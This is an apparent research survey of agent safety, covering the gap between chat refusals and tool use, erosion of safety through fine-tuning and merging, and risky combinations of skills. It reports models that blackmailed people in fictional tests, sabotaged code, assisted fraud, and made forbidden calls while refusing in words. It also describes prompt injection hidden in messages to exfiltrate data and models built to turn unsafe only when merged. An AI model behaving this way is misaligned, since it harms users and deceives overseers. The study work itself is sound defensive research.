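Adding the penalty after a model had learned to break rules only partly corrected the behavior. When Shen continued training such a model on reward alone, it broke a rule in 44 of 48 runs on the computing jobs. When the continued training included the penalty, it broke a rule in 34 of 48. In the separate test with the penalty from the start, the figure was 4 of 48.

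All these results come from one small model, with a single trained version per method in each comparison, so another training run might give different numbers. Shen also built almost all the environments, stated the rules in the instructions and made sure a permitted route existed. Real work often has unstated rules, and sometimes no permitted way to finish. Nobody has tested whether larger models pick up more or fewer violations from this kind of training.

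### From conversation to action

Language models learn much of their caution in conversation, where developers train them to refuse harmful requests in words. A model acting as an agent must also avoid harmful tool calls, which are commands that make other programs act, for example to open a patient's record or send a payment.

By 2024 there was evidence that a model that refuses harmful requests in chat may still act on them as an agent. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a study in which Kumar and colleagues found that a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks that people had reworded, though it refused the same requests in chat. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models in February 2026, in fields such as finance, law and medicine. Under ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs with harmful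 requests, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Claude's lead came largely from not using tools at all. Among runs with at least one tool call, every model was safe in less than a quarter.

A reminder to check authorisation helped all six models, raising their rates to between 38% and 95%. With the reminder, Cartagena and Teixeira still counted 219 runs in which a model refused in words but made a forbidden call anyway. When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals came with a forbidden call. An outside filter that blocked such calls reduced leaks of personal data but didn't measurably reduce how often the models attempted the calls.

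A model's refusal rate in chat is also a poor guide to how it will act with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) compared five open models on matched requests with and without tools. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat, and Command R 7B refused 67%. With tools available, Qwen made an unsafe call for 52% of the requests it had refused in chat, and Command R did so for 10%. The other three models fell in between. The requests with tools mentioned the tools by name, so the wording may explain part of the gap.

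Looking for an explanation, Gupta and colleagues found that an internal signal associated with refusing was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in the fifth, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. At least 80% of the calls the models still made were unsafe, so the signal seems to have more effect on whether a model uses tools than on how carefully it uses them.

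The gap is also wide in robots, even those controlled by recent models. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five dangerous requests, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. On a physical robot, six of the models refused in 18% of 612 trials in which they directed the gripper's position. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the physical robot.

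Poor perception causes some of these failures, because the models often misidentified the objects, but it can't explain all of them. For three of the requests, Sun and colleagues gave the models a list of the objects on the table. With this list, the models refused in 172 of 210 samples when asked to describe a plan in words, but never refused when controlling the simulated robot. On the physical robot, models went along with the burner request in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire in any of them, though the same models cite these dangers in text. Each request had only one wording, so the exact rates could change with others.

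Besides refusing harmful requests, an agent needs to be cautious when carrying out harmless ones, because it can cause harm along the way. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), four leading coding agents completed 95.1% of their tasks on average, and in 58.2% of all cases they completed the task but also caused the harm being tested for. Every case was one that could lead to such harm, so the rate in ordinary coding work is probably lower.

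### Conversation training that did carry over

Some training in conversation does affect how models act. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response after its Claude 4 models blackmailed people in fictional tests. Nearly all of those models' safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, and the researchers now think this was the main cause of the blackmail.

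Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples much like the tests, in which the assistant passes up an unethical way to reach its goal. This lowered the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations lowered it to about 1%. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, without using any tools or facing a dilemma of its own. When they left out the step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

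Advice about other people's dilemmas therefore changed what the model did in its own, provided that the advice was good. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that two models with identical safety fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their principles they had been trained on earlier. Both results support the idea that reasons carry over better than examples of good behaviour alone, but they come mainly from Anthropic's own models and tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that still sabotaged code and assisted fraud when they acted as agents.

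Plain refusals can carry over too, but less predictably. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) trained seven small open models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless answers, with no tool calls in the training data. Afterwards, three models called a web-page reader for roughly half, 30% and 28% of harmful requests, down by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points respectively, and still made nearly all the harmless calls. Of the other four models, one made noticeably fewer harmless calls, two stopped making them and one produced garbled, repeated calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much of this variation is chance.

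Caution learned through tools may carry over more easily to other tools. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) reports tests of several defences that had learned only from 55 tasks with files. The agents then worked with eight unfamiliar systems, including a database and a shopping site. Without a defence, 41.0% to 63.4% of attacks succeeded. One existing defence reduced this to between 15.9% and 33.6%, and the paper's own method did better in nearly every case.

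### Adding skills to the weights

Shen's models learned new skills by further training. Developers do the same when they fine-tune a model, training it on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. They can change all the model's weights, or freeze them and train a small add-on called an adapter, which they can remove or replace later. Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models by arithmetic, with no further training.

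All these methods add something to a model's weights, and simple vectors show how that can affect caution. Suppose a model has only two weights. Safety training changed them by $s = (4, 0)$, and training for a new task changes them by $t = (-1, 3)$. Together the changes are

$$s + t = (4,0) + (-1,3) = (3,3)$$

The task update has cancelled a quarter of the safety update. In general, the share that remains along the direction of $s$ is

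$$1 + \frac{s \cdot t}{\lVert s \rVert^2} = 1 - \frac{4}{16} = 0.75$$

If the model refuses a harmful request only when its first weight is at least 3.5, it now complies, even if the examples for the new task were harmless.

Merging can weaken caution without any such conflict. If one model has the safety update $(4, 0)$ and another has only a task update of $(0, 3)$, their average is $(2, 1.5)$, which keeps only half the safety update. But if both models began as copies of the same safe model, both contain $s$, and averaging keeps all of it, though their task updates can still cancel part of it, as in the first example. A real model has billions of weights, and its behaviour doesn't change in proportion to them, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide.

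### Harmless training, harmful result

Something like the cancellation in the first example also happens in real language models. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), studies since 2023 have found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety and that the choice of examples matters. He et al. (2024) showed that harmless examples weaken safety when they resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations.

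The effect also occurs in models that process sound. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three models and four harmless datasets. Fewer than 10% of attempts to get around the models' refusals succeeded before fine-tuning, and up to 87.12% succeeded afterwards. The highest rate came from examples selected for their closeness to harmful material, so an ordinary dataset may do much less damage. But a developer who checks only whether the examples are harmless would not be able to tell the two kinds of dataset apart.

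### Which caution survives a merge

Results from merging models are mixed, though many of them fit the arithmetic above. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports a test of merged Llama 2 models, each built from two of five task-specific models that came from the same safe original. All ten merged models complied with plainly harmful requests at a rate at or near zero. Merging a safe model with the version from before its safety training makes it less safe. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), scores on a test of toxic language fell towards the earlier version's level as its share in the mixture grew.

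Hammoud and colleagues found in 2024 that a single unsafe model can make a merged model unsafe. Checking each model separately does not always reveal the danger. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can deliberately prepare models that refuse harmful requests on their own but answer up to 85.4% of them once merged.

Even two forms of caution can interfere with each other. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model with a billion weights to grade how harmful medical requests are on a four-level scale. They trained another copy to refuse disguised harmful requests, then merged the two copies in four ways. The table shows two of these methods, a plain average and DARE-TIES, which randomly drops some weight changes and favours the larger of those that remain.

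| Model | Correct grades | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models kept most of the refusals but graded worse than random guessing, which would get 25% right. Training a model to grade had nearly eliminated its refusals before any merge, possibly because it had learned to answer requests with a grade.

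The two updates were almost at right angles, so they hardly opposed each other. But within each layer of the model, the update for refusing was four to five times as large as the one for grading. In the two-weight example, averaging updates of $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ gives $(2.5, 0.5)$. Both are halved, but the larger one may still be enough to change behaviour.

Choudhary and colleagues tested this explanation by training both copies on equal amounts of data, which made the refusal update smaller. With DARE-TIES, correct grades then rose to 20.0%, but refusals fell to 29.2%. With a plain average, grading did not recover at all, so the size of the updates can't be the only cause. These results cover one small model and one pair of skills, always merged in equal shares.

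### Repairing lost caution

Developers can try to restore caution after fine-tuning. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method by Bhardwaj and colleagues that reverses such losses by merging weights back in. In the example, a developer could add another $(1, 0)$ to the weights $(3, 3)$ to restore the full safety update and keep the 3 that the new task needs. This is harder in a real model because nobody knows exactly which weights serve which purpose. LED-Merging, a method from 2025, therefore estimates which parts of the network matter for each ability and tries to keep conflicting updates apart. Choudhary and colleagues suggest testing LED-Merging on their two skills but have not yet done so.

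Further training can repair a model only partly, as it did with Shen's rule-breaking model. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example from a model that describes images. After narrow fine-tuning, one of its answers scored 95 for harmful or distorted content. Further training on harmless examples lowered the score to 55, but the new answer still contained stereotypes about the person in the picture.

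## Are agent skills that are safe alone safe together?

An agent skill is a folder of instructions that a model reads while it works. Adding a skill doesn't change the model's weights, so the caution from its training stays in place, whereas fine-tuning and merging can damage that caution by changing the weights. Two harmless skills can still be dangerous together, for example if one lets the agent read private files and the other lets it send data out. Studies from 2026 found many such pairs, though far fewer than an automatic scan suggests. They also found that the same skills can lead to harm with one model but not another.

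### What an agent skill contains

According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md. The file begins with the skill's name and a description of what it does and when to use it, followed by instructions in ordinary text. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

An agent loads skills in three stages. At startup, it reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per skill. When a task seems to match a description, it reads that skill's full instructions, which should be shorter than 5,000 tokens. It opens scripts and other files only when it needs them. This saves a lot of reading, but it also means the agent chooses a skill before seeing any warnings in the instructions.

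The skill format does little for safety. An option in reinforcement learning defines the states it can start in and a rule for stopping, whereas an agent skill has a sentence or two about when to use it. No field lists actions the skill must avoid or other skills that conflict with it. An experimental field lists pre-approved tools, but not all platforms support it. The official validation tool checks the file's header and the naming rules, but not what the instructions and scripts do.

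Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. On 22 October 2026, it handed the standard over to a foundation it had set up with Block and OpenAI under the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). By then, more than 70 agent platforms supported the format, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and people had published 1 million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the standard as individuals, and according to Jones's *Agent Skills* (2026), a steering committee from several companies will guide it. Security guidance for people who write and install skills was still only part of a proposed roadmap.

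### Checking skills one at a time

The usual safety check on public registries such as ClawHub is to scan each skill separately for malicious instructions, flaws in its scripts and the kinds of access it needs. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study in which 26.1% of skills had at least one vulnerability. Attackers can also write a skill's instructions to mislead an agent, a threat that *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) covers.

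*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what a scan of individual skills misses, using a research assistant that only reads files and a helper that only contacts outside services. Neither can leak a file by itself, but an agent with both can read a private document and send it to a stranger. Spera (2026) proves that safe sets of capabilities can become unsafe when combined, but the theorem doesn't show how often this happens with real skills.

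### How many pairs are risky?

To find out, Wang and colleagues tried to download all 5,128 skills they could find on ClawHub and succeeded with 1,520. They then searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, using passwords or other credentials, sending data over the network and starting programs. They also listed ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data, which together allow a leak.

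Let $\mathrm{Cap}(A)$ be the set of capabilities found in skill $A$, and $F$ a forbidden combination. A skill passes on its own if it contains no such $F$ in full. The scanner flags a pair of passing skills if

$$F \subseteq \mathrm{Cap}(A) \cup \mathrm{Cap}(B)$$

for at least one $F$. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 already had a forbidden combination by themselves. The other 651 passed and formed 211,575 pairs, of which the scanner flagged 47,075, or 22.25%. Nearly three quarters of the flagged pairs could read files and send data.

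This rate overstates the risk, partly because the scanner makes many mistakes. It searches ordinary prose as well as code, so a phrase such as "no API keys needed" can count as a sign that a skill uses credentials. Wang and colleagues compared its labels with a language model's on 50 skills, scoring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement averaged 0.17 overall and was 0.03 for reading files, the capability behind most of the flagged pairs.

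Even when both capabilities are real, the two skills may have no plausible reason to work on the same data. A skill that reads recipes and one that controls the lights could in theory leak a file between them, but no ordinary task would cause this.

Wang and colleagues checked 200 flags, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models judged each flag, and a person made the final decision. Only 39 of the flags were real risks. After weighting for how common each combination is, they estimate that 18.2% of all flags are real risks, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.3% to 27.4%. For the most common combination, reading files and sending data, 2 of the 20 flags were real risks.

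A pair can have several flags, so the share of flagged pairs that are risky may differ from the 18.2% of flags that were real risks. Across all 78,878 flags, that rate implies about 14,400 real risks. If each one belonged to a different pair, 6.8% of all pairs would be risky. If a pair's flags were always either all real risks or all false alarms, the share would be about 4%. It could be even lower, because real risks may cluster in a few pairs.

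A weakness of the check is that only one person did it, after seeing both models' verdicts. That person never overruled the models on the 159 flags where they agreed. The models may have been right every time, but someone who hadn't seen their verdicts might have disagreed with some of them.

Even a rate of 4% adds up when an agent has many skills. Ten skills form 45 pairs. If a user picked ten skills at random from those that passed, the scanner would flag about ten pairs on average, and about two would be real risks. Users don't pick at random, and someone who wants an assistant for email and documents is more likely than most to install skills that share data.

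### The same request with different skills

A risky pair of skills makes harm possible, but the agent still has to cause it. Wang and colleagues tested whether models would do so by directly asking them to download a script from the internet and run it. They described to each model real pairs of skills that together made this possible, and switched off the usual requests for permission.

Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with the request in all 39 trials, although in three it only downloaded the script. In a stricter repeat with nine trials per model, Haiku issued both commands every time. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused once, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. Six models from other companies were also tested, answering in text without tools. The most compliant of these complied in all nine trials and the least compliant in one.

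Sonnet's refusals in one test were also a poor guide to its behaviour in a similar one. It never attempted a forbidden action in 80 trials with real skills, but it did in 10 of 27 trials when Wang and colleagues gave it a short description of two capabilities instead.

To see whether the skills themselves made a difference, Wang and colleagues kept the request the same and changed only what was installed. They ran this control three times on each of the six models from other companies:

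| Installed skills | Complied |
|---|---|
| none | 17 of 18 |
| first skill of the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| second skill of the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| an unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| the risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often when they had no skills, and no more often with the risky pair than with an unrelated pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that the combination of skills determines what an agent can do, but whether it does so depends on the model.

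The control supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. The models had no tools, so the test measured their willingness to help and couldn't show whether a pair of skills made an action possible. Because 17 of 18 complied at the start, there was also almost no room for an increase. The control also left out the Claude models, whose responses to the request had differed sharply.

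On some platforms, an agent gets access to files and networks only through its skills, so installing a second skill can open a new route. But many coding agents can run any command on the user's computer. They can already read files and send data, so a new skill gives them instructions rather than access. The Claude models in these tests had this kind of command-line access.

### When one skill's output becomes another's input

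Access is only one way in which skills can interact. An agent keeps the results of one skill in view while it uses the next, and it may rely on them more than it should. Xie and colleagues study three forms of this: a result can become a target for the next skill, a reason to trust something, or an apparent permission. They write the risk of a path through several skills as

$$r = a\,q$$

where $a$ is the probability that the agent follows the path and $q$ the probability of harm if it does. Inspecting each skill separately gives no estimate of either number.

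Xie and colleagues built simulated files, services, schedules and approval systems, and counted a run as harmful only if the agent changed something in them in a specified way. Describing a harmful action, or using a skill without any effect, didn't count. This makes the results more reliable than a count of worrying sentences, though a simulated system is simpler than a real office.

In the tests on targets, one skill could only look for things and another could change them, so an agent with both could find a file or device and then alter it. Nine models worked through 150 cases, five times each. No runs were harmful with the first skill alone, and 1.4% were harmful with the second alone. With both, 33.6% were harmful, even though the request used ordinary language and didn't tell the agent to link the two skills. Spelling out the link raised the rate only to 35.9%.

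The rates for single skills are low largely because a run counts only if the agent finds a target and then acts on it. The differences between models are more informative. With both skills and an ordinary request, the rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.4% for GPT-5.4, 48.1% for GPT-5.5 and 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

Trust in another skill's endorsement had a larger effect. Each of five models decided 401 times whether to install a harmful skill, with and without an earlier endorsement from a skill that reviews security. On average, they installed it in 1.1% of trials without the endorsement and 83.9% with it. Four of the models installed the endorsed skill in more than 96% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 25%.

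This is a serious failure, but not all the parts were safe. The skill being installed was harmful, and the reviewer had wrongly endorsed it. The test shows how far one false "safe" verdict can spread. A registry's "Clean" label could plausibly have the same effect on an agent that reads it, although Xie and colleagues didn't test that.

In the third set of tests, ten models had to approve or reject risky requests in areas such as finance, privacy and staffing. They approved 15.7% of requests after reading unrelated material, 27.0% after reading an ordinary description of the task, and 34.0% after a skill returned a favourable assessment that did not formally grant permission.

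At first sight, the skill's advice doubled the rate of risky approvals. But in the middle condition no skill had given any advice, and the rate still rose by 11 points. For 52 of the 118 cases, Xie and colleagues could also test a skill that reported plain findings with no hint of approval:

| What the model read first | Risky requests approved |
|---|---|
| unrelated material | 14.6% |
| ordinary description of the task | 35.1% |
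| a skill's plain findings | 18.4% |
| a skill's favourable assessment | 39.6% |

Most of the increase therefore appeared without any output from another skill. Plain findings barely raised approvals, and the models were much more careful after reading them than after the ordinary description. This suggests that a reviewing skill should report what it found without giving a verdict on whether to go ahead.

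### Harmless steps, harmful requests

Skills also give an agent know-how that it can use for bad purposes. Zhang, Shen and colleagues measured this in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (November 2026) by giving five models the same harmful requests with and without harmless skills. In one example, an agent without skills was asked to microwave a mobile phone, recognised the danger and refused. With general instructions for handling household objects, it still recognised the danger but put the phone in the microwave and turned it on.

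Zhang and colleagues used 316 harmful requests from three existing sets of tests, covering household robots, online tools and general computer work. They made most of the skills from records of successful, harmless tasks. For each request, the agent received the three skills that matched it best. These skills raised success on harmless tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points. They also raised the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action by 10.3 points, and this share rose for every model on every set of tests. Skills written by experts raised the share by 12.7 points.

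Of 151 runs that were safe without skills, 50 became unsafe with them, while only 11 of 165 unsafe runs became safe. These counts match the results of a single model, Qwen3-30B. Some runs would probably have changed anyway, because a model may act differently when it gets the same request twice, but chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent did something dangerous but failed to finish the harmful task, so a test that counts only finished tasks would have missed them.

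To find out which part of a skill was responsible, Zhang and colleagues removed either the numbered steps or the description. They also tried replacing each skill with the original records it came from. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action, again for Qwen3-30B:

| What the agent received | Household | Online tools | Computer work |
|---|---|---|---|
| no skills | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% |
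| full skills | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% |
| skills without steps | 67.3% | 16.8% | 58.5% |
| steps without description | 78.7% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| original records | 70.7% | 24.8% | 60.0% |

Without the steps, two of the three rates fell below those of an agent with no skills, and the increase in the third shrank by more than half. The steps therefore seem to account for most of the added danger. They also make the skill useful, so a designer can't simply delete them. The original records had less effect than the skills made from them, perhaps because finished instructions are easier to follow than a log of past actions.

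The checks in the skills are about completing the task. One skill for slicing objects tells the agent to confirm that it has found the object and that the cut worked, but doesn't tell it to consider what the object is or why someone wants it sliced. More practice doesn't add this caution. When Zhang and colleagues revised the skills 100 times, keeping only changes that helped with harmless tasks, success rose by a further 9.6 points and unsafe actions by 4.9.

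These results show that a harmless skill can be dangerous when combined with a harmful request. They are weaker evidence about combining skills with each other, because the main comparison is between no skills and three, without testing one or two.

### Why the two studies disagree

In Wang and colleagues' control, models were less willing to help with a harmful request when they had skills, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, skills led to more harm. The most likely explanation is that only the skills in the second study fitted the request.

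Zhang and colleagues' own comparison supports this. Besides the matching skills, they tried random skills from the same collection and neutral text of the same length. Averaged over all models and tests, the rates of unsafe action were:

| What the agent received | Unsafe action |
|---|---|
| nothing extra | 43.1% |
| neutral text | 39.1% |
| random skills | 43.4% |
| matching skills | 53.4% |

Only the matching skills raised the average by more than a fraction of a point. Neutral text lowered it slightly, as the installed skills did in Wang and colleagues' control. One skill in their risky pair was for taking notes, which has little to do with downloading and running a script. The request already named both steps, so a skill could not add any know-how.

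The two studies also measured different things. A model can agree to something in text without being able to do it, but an agent has to carry out the action correctly. In Xie and colleagues' formula, matching instructions may raise $q$ by making an attempt more likely to work, even if the model is no more willing to try. The example of the phone in the microwave suggests they can also raise $a$, since the agent had refused without them.

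The models also differed, so relevance may not be the whole explanation. To settle this, an experiment would have to give the same agents working tools and the same request, then compare how they behave with no skills, one relevant skill, two relevant skills and two irrelevant skills.

### Testing every ingredient separately

*Unsafe Only in Combination*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, describes a more systematic test of this kind, for tools rather than skills. The test, CCL-Bench, uses matched variants of tasks from existing security tests, with different combinations of risky elements. A typical case involves three: a message from an untrusted source, a private database and a tool that can send data out. Each is useful by itself, but when all three are present, an attacker can hide an instruction in the message that makes the agent send out the private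 data.

Matched variants make it possible to separate the danger of the combination from the dangers of its parts. Let $f$ be the rate of successful attacks with the ingredients in its subscript. One standard measure of the effect that appears only when all three are present is

$$I = f_{123} - (f_{12} + f_{13} + f_{23}) + (f_1 + f_2 + f_3) - f_0$$

where $f_0$ is the rate with none of them. Suppose attacks succeed 0% of the time with no ingredients, 1% with any one, 2% with any two and 30% with all three. Then $I = 30 - 6 + 3 - 0 = 27$, so 27 of the 30 points come from the full combination. If the risks simply added up, all three would give 3% and $I$ would be 0.

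The same work introduces a shield, CAPSPLIT-IB, that checks for dangerous combinations while the agent is running. It connects all the ingredients of each combination with a weighted link. When a tool call would be unsafe, the shield makes the smallest change that fixes it. For example, it might remove private data from an email instead of blocking the email.

The shield cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 27.03% to 1.18%. On tasks that depended on context, the agent also remained more useful with the shield than with defences that track data flow. These tests mainly cover hidden instructions from outsiders, so the results may not carry over to harmful requests from the user or false endorsements from another skill. The shield also has to be given the dangerous combinations, much as a filter on a robot arm has to be given a list of obstacles.

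### Where to put the check

Skills can be checked as early as installation. Wang and colleagues propose a program that compares an agent's capabilities before and after a new skill is added. The program blocks the skill if it completes one of the most serious combinations of capabilities, and gives a warning if the combination is less serious. The check takes less than a millisecond and can stop a dangerous pair of skills before it causes harm.

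The check's main problem is false alarms. One combination it blocks is credentials plus network access, and 15 of the 20 flags that Wang and colleagues checked for that combination were wrong. Users who see many needless warnings will probably start to click through them. The check also responds only to new combinations. Once a user has accepted a skill that can both read files and send data, it gives no warning when later skills add more ways to do the same, although a second, more detailed mode still lists the risky pairs. Because the check examines only capabilities, it can't detect a false endorsement or useful steps for a harmful request.

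Runtime checks avoid many of these false alarms because they examine what the agent is about to do. Zhang and colleagues tried one modelled on *ToolSafe* (2026), which reviews each tool call before the agent carries it out. Their guard is a language model that receives the request, the proposed call and up to 20 earlier steps, but not the text of the skills. If it blocks a call, the run ends.

With full skills, the guard cut Qwen3-30B's unsafe actions from 86.7% to 44.0% on household tasks, from 30.7% to 6.9% with online tools and from 66.2% to 20.0% on computer work. It also lowered success on harmless tasks by 3 to 8 points, but the agent still did better than with neither skills nor guard. The 44% on household tasks is still far too high for a real kitchen. The 20-step limit could also matter in long jobs, because the guard may no longer see that the agent opened a confidential file much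 earlier.

A fixed rule can keep track for longer. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, attach to each piece of data a list of the places it may go. If the agent combines data $x$ and $y$ into a new text $z$, the new list contains only the places allowed for both:

$$B(z) = B(x) \cap B(y)$$

A summary that draws on both a public web page and a confidential report can then go only where the report may go. Data's permissions can only narrow, however many skills handle it. Jiang and colleagues limit their claims to data the system can track and tools with trustworthy descriptions. If a script inside a skill sent the report out directly, the rule might never be applied.

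The third possibility is to rely on the model's own judgement, which requires no list of dangers and so in principle covers harms that nobody anticipated. But that judgement varies too much to be the only safeguard. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) describes agents that read or printed sensitive files during harmless tasks, even with no skill installed. Zhang and colleagues' agent recognised that heating a phone was dangerous but still heated it.

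A user can also lose this protection by changing models. In Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 turned one skill's findings into a harmful action about ten times as often as the older GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 was much harder to mislead with an endorsement than Opus 4.5, but slightly more likely to link two skills harmfully. None of the three skill studies tested models as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so rates for newer models may be quite different.

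Checks on an agent's behaviour as it runs have the best evidence so far, because harm fell greatly on matched tests in both Zhang and colleagues' study and the shield study. A check at installation is more useful for deciding which skills to keep apart. If a platform runs the skill that reads private files in a separate session with no network access, the agent can't pass those files straight to a skill that sends data, whichever model it uses.

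## When is the whole provably as safe as its parts?

A combination of skills is provably safe if every skill, starting from any state in one shared safe set, stays in that set at every step. Checking each skill by itself doesn't guarantee that the combination is safe, because some harms need two capabilities at once, and two skills may each supply one. A check on a single skill therefore has to cover the situations that the other skills can create.

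### One safe set for every skill

Let $S$ be the shared safe set and $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ the robot's skills. Each skill must meet this condition:

$$\text{if } s \in S, \text{ then every state that can follow } \pi_i(s) \text{ is also in } S$$

If the robot starts in $S$, it can run the skills in any order, interrupt them or switch between them at every step without leaving $S$. The proof is by induction. The robot is in $S$ at step 0. If it is in $S$ at step $t$, one of the skills chooses the next action, and the condition holds for all of them, so the robot is still in $S$ at step $t+1$. The proof doesn't depend on how the robot picks the skill, so even a random choice is safe, though the robot may not accomplish anything.

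For the robot that runs down a corridor towards a staircase, the shared set could contain every state in which it still has room to stop. The stopping skill meets the condition because it brakes, but the corridor skill doesn't because it brings the robot to the doorway too fast. An engineer can find this fault by checking the corridor skill alone.

The proof requires all skills to share the same safe set. Suppose a road-crossing skill's safe set includes the middle of the road as long as the robot keeps moving, but a waiting skill's safe set includes only the pavement. Each skill may stay within its own set, but switching from crossing to waiting halfway across is dangerous because the robot is then outside the waiting skill's safe set.

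The condition must also hold at every step. A limit on expected harm isn't enough, because harm and small risks both add up over a sequence of skills. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, a risk of one in a million per step allows a 3.5% risk per hour.

Finally, the proof holds only if nothing outside the model changes. On a wet floor the robot needs more room to stop, so some states in $S$ are no longer safe. Other people can also change which states are safe, so the state has to include their positions, and "every state that can follow" has to account for anything they might do next.

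### Blended actions

The induction works because one of the skills chooses each action. But generalized policy improvement (GPI) can pick an action that no stored skill would take, and the condition on the skills gives no information about that action.

The proof works again if the agent chooses only from a set of safe actions:

$$A_S(s) = \{\,a : \text{every state that can follow } a \text{ in } s \text{ is in } S\,\}$$

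This set must never be empty while the agent is in $S$. One skill that meets the original condition is enough to ensure this, because its own action is always in the set. The agent can then blend its skills with a restricted form of GPI,

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_{a \,\in\, A_S(s)}\ \max_i\ Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

and the same induction shows that it stays in $S$.

If all the stored skills are safe, the restriction doesn't weaken GPI's guarantee, because the proof only needs each skill's next action to be allowed, and a safe skill's action always is. So the blend is still at least as good as every stored skill for the combined goal. The restriction also protects against bad chords. The delivery robot that plays "hasty minus careful" earns points for falling. But if every step on the bridge risks a fall, the bridge lies outside $S$, so no chord can send the robot there.

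The set of safe actions can become empty if the designer defines $S$ carelessly, for instance by ignoring the robot's speed. Two safety filters can also together rule out every action, much as two separately learned bans ruled out both branches of a fork. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives the example of automated train doors, which must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. Someone has to resolve such conflicts before the train runs.

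### When a harm needs two capabilities

Agent skills are easier to describe by what they make possible. Suppose an agent has a set of capabilities and can gain more through rules. Each rule has one or more capabilities as premises and another as its conclusion, and an agent with all the premises gains the conclusion. The closure of a set $X$, written $\mathrm{cl}(X)$, is everything the agent can reach from $X$ by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

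Let $A$ be reading private files, $B$ sending data out and $f$ leaking a private file, which is forbidden. The only rule is that $A$ and $B$ together give $f$. Then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{A\}) = \{A\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{B\}) = \{B\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{A,B\}) = \{A,B,f\}$$

so $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are safe and their union isn't.

This can't happen if every rule has a single premise, such as "an agent that can run any program can read files". To see why, take any capability in $\mathrm{cl}(X \cup Y)$ and trace it back through the rules. Each rule leads back to exactly one earlier capability, so the chain ends at one capability that the agent had at the start. If that one belongs to $X$, the agent could have followed the whole chain with $X$ alone, and the same is true for $Y$. Therefore

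$$\mathrm{cl}(X \cup Y) = \mathrm{cl}(X) \cup \mathrm{cl}(Y)$$

and if neither closure on the right contains a forbidden capability, the one on the left doesn't either.

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that the union of two safe sets of capabilities is not always safe. The smallest counterexample has three capabilities and one rule with two premises, as above. Spera states the single-premise result only for sets whose closures don't overlap, but the proof doesn't need that condition. The application to AI agents is new, but the mathematics isn't, as Spera acknowledges. Logicians already knew that rules with several premises behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions.

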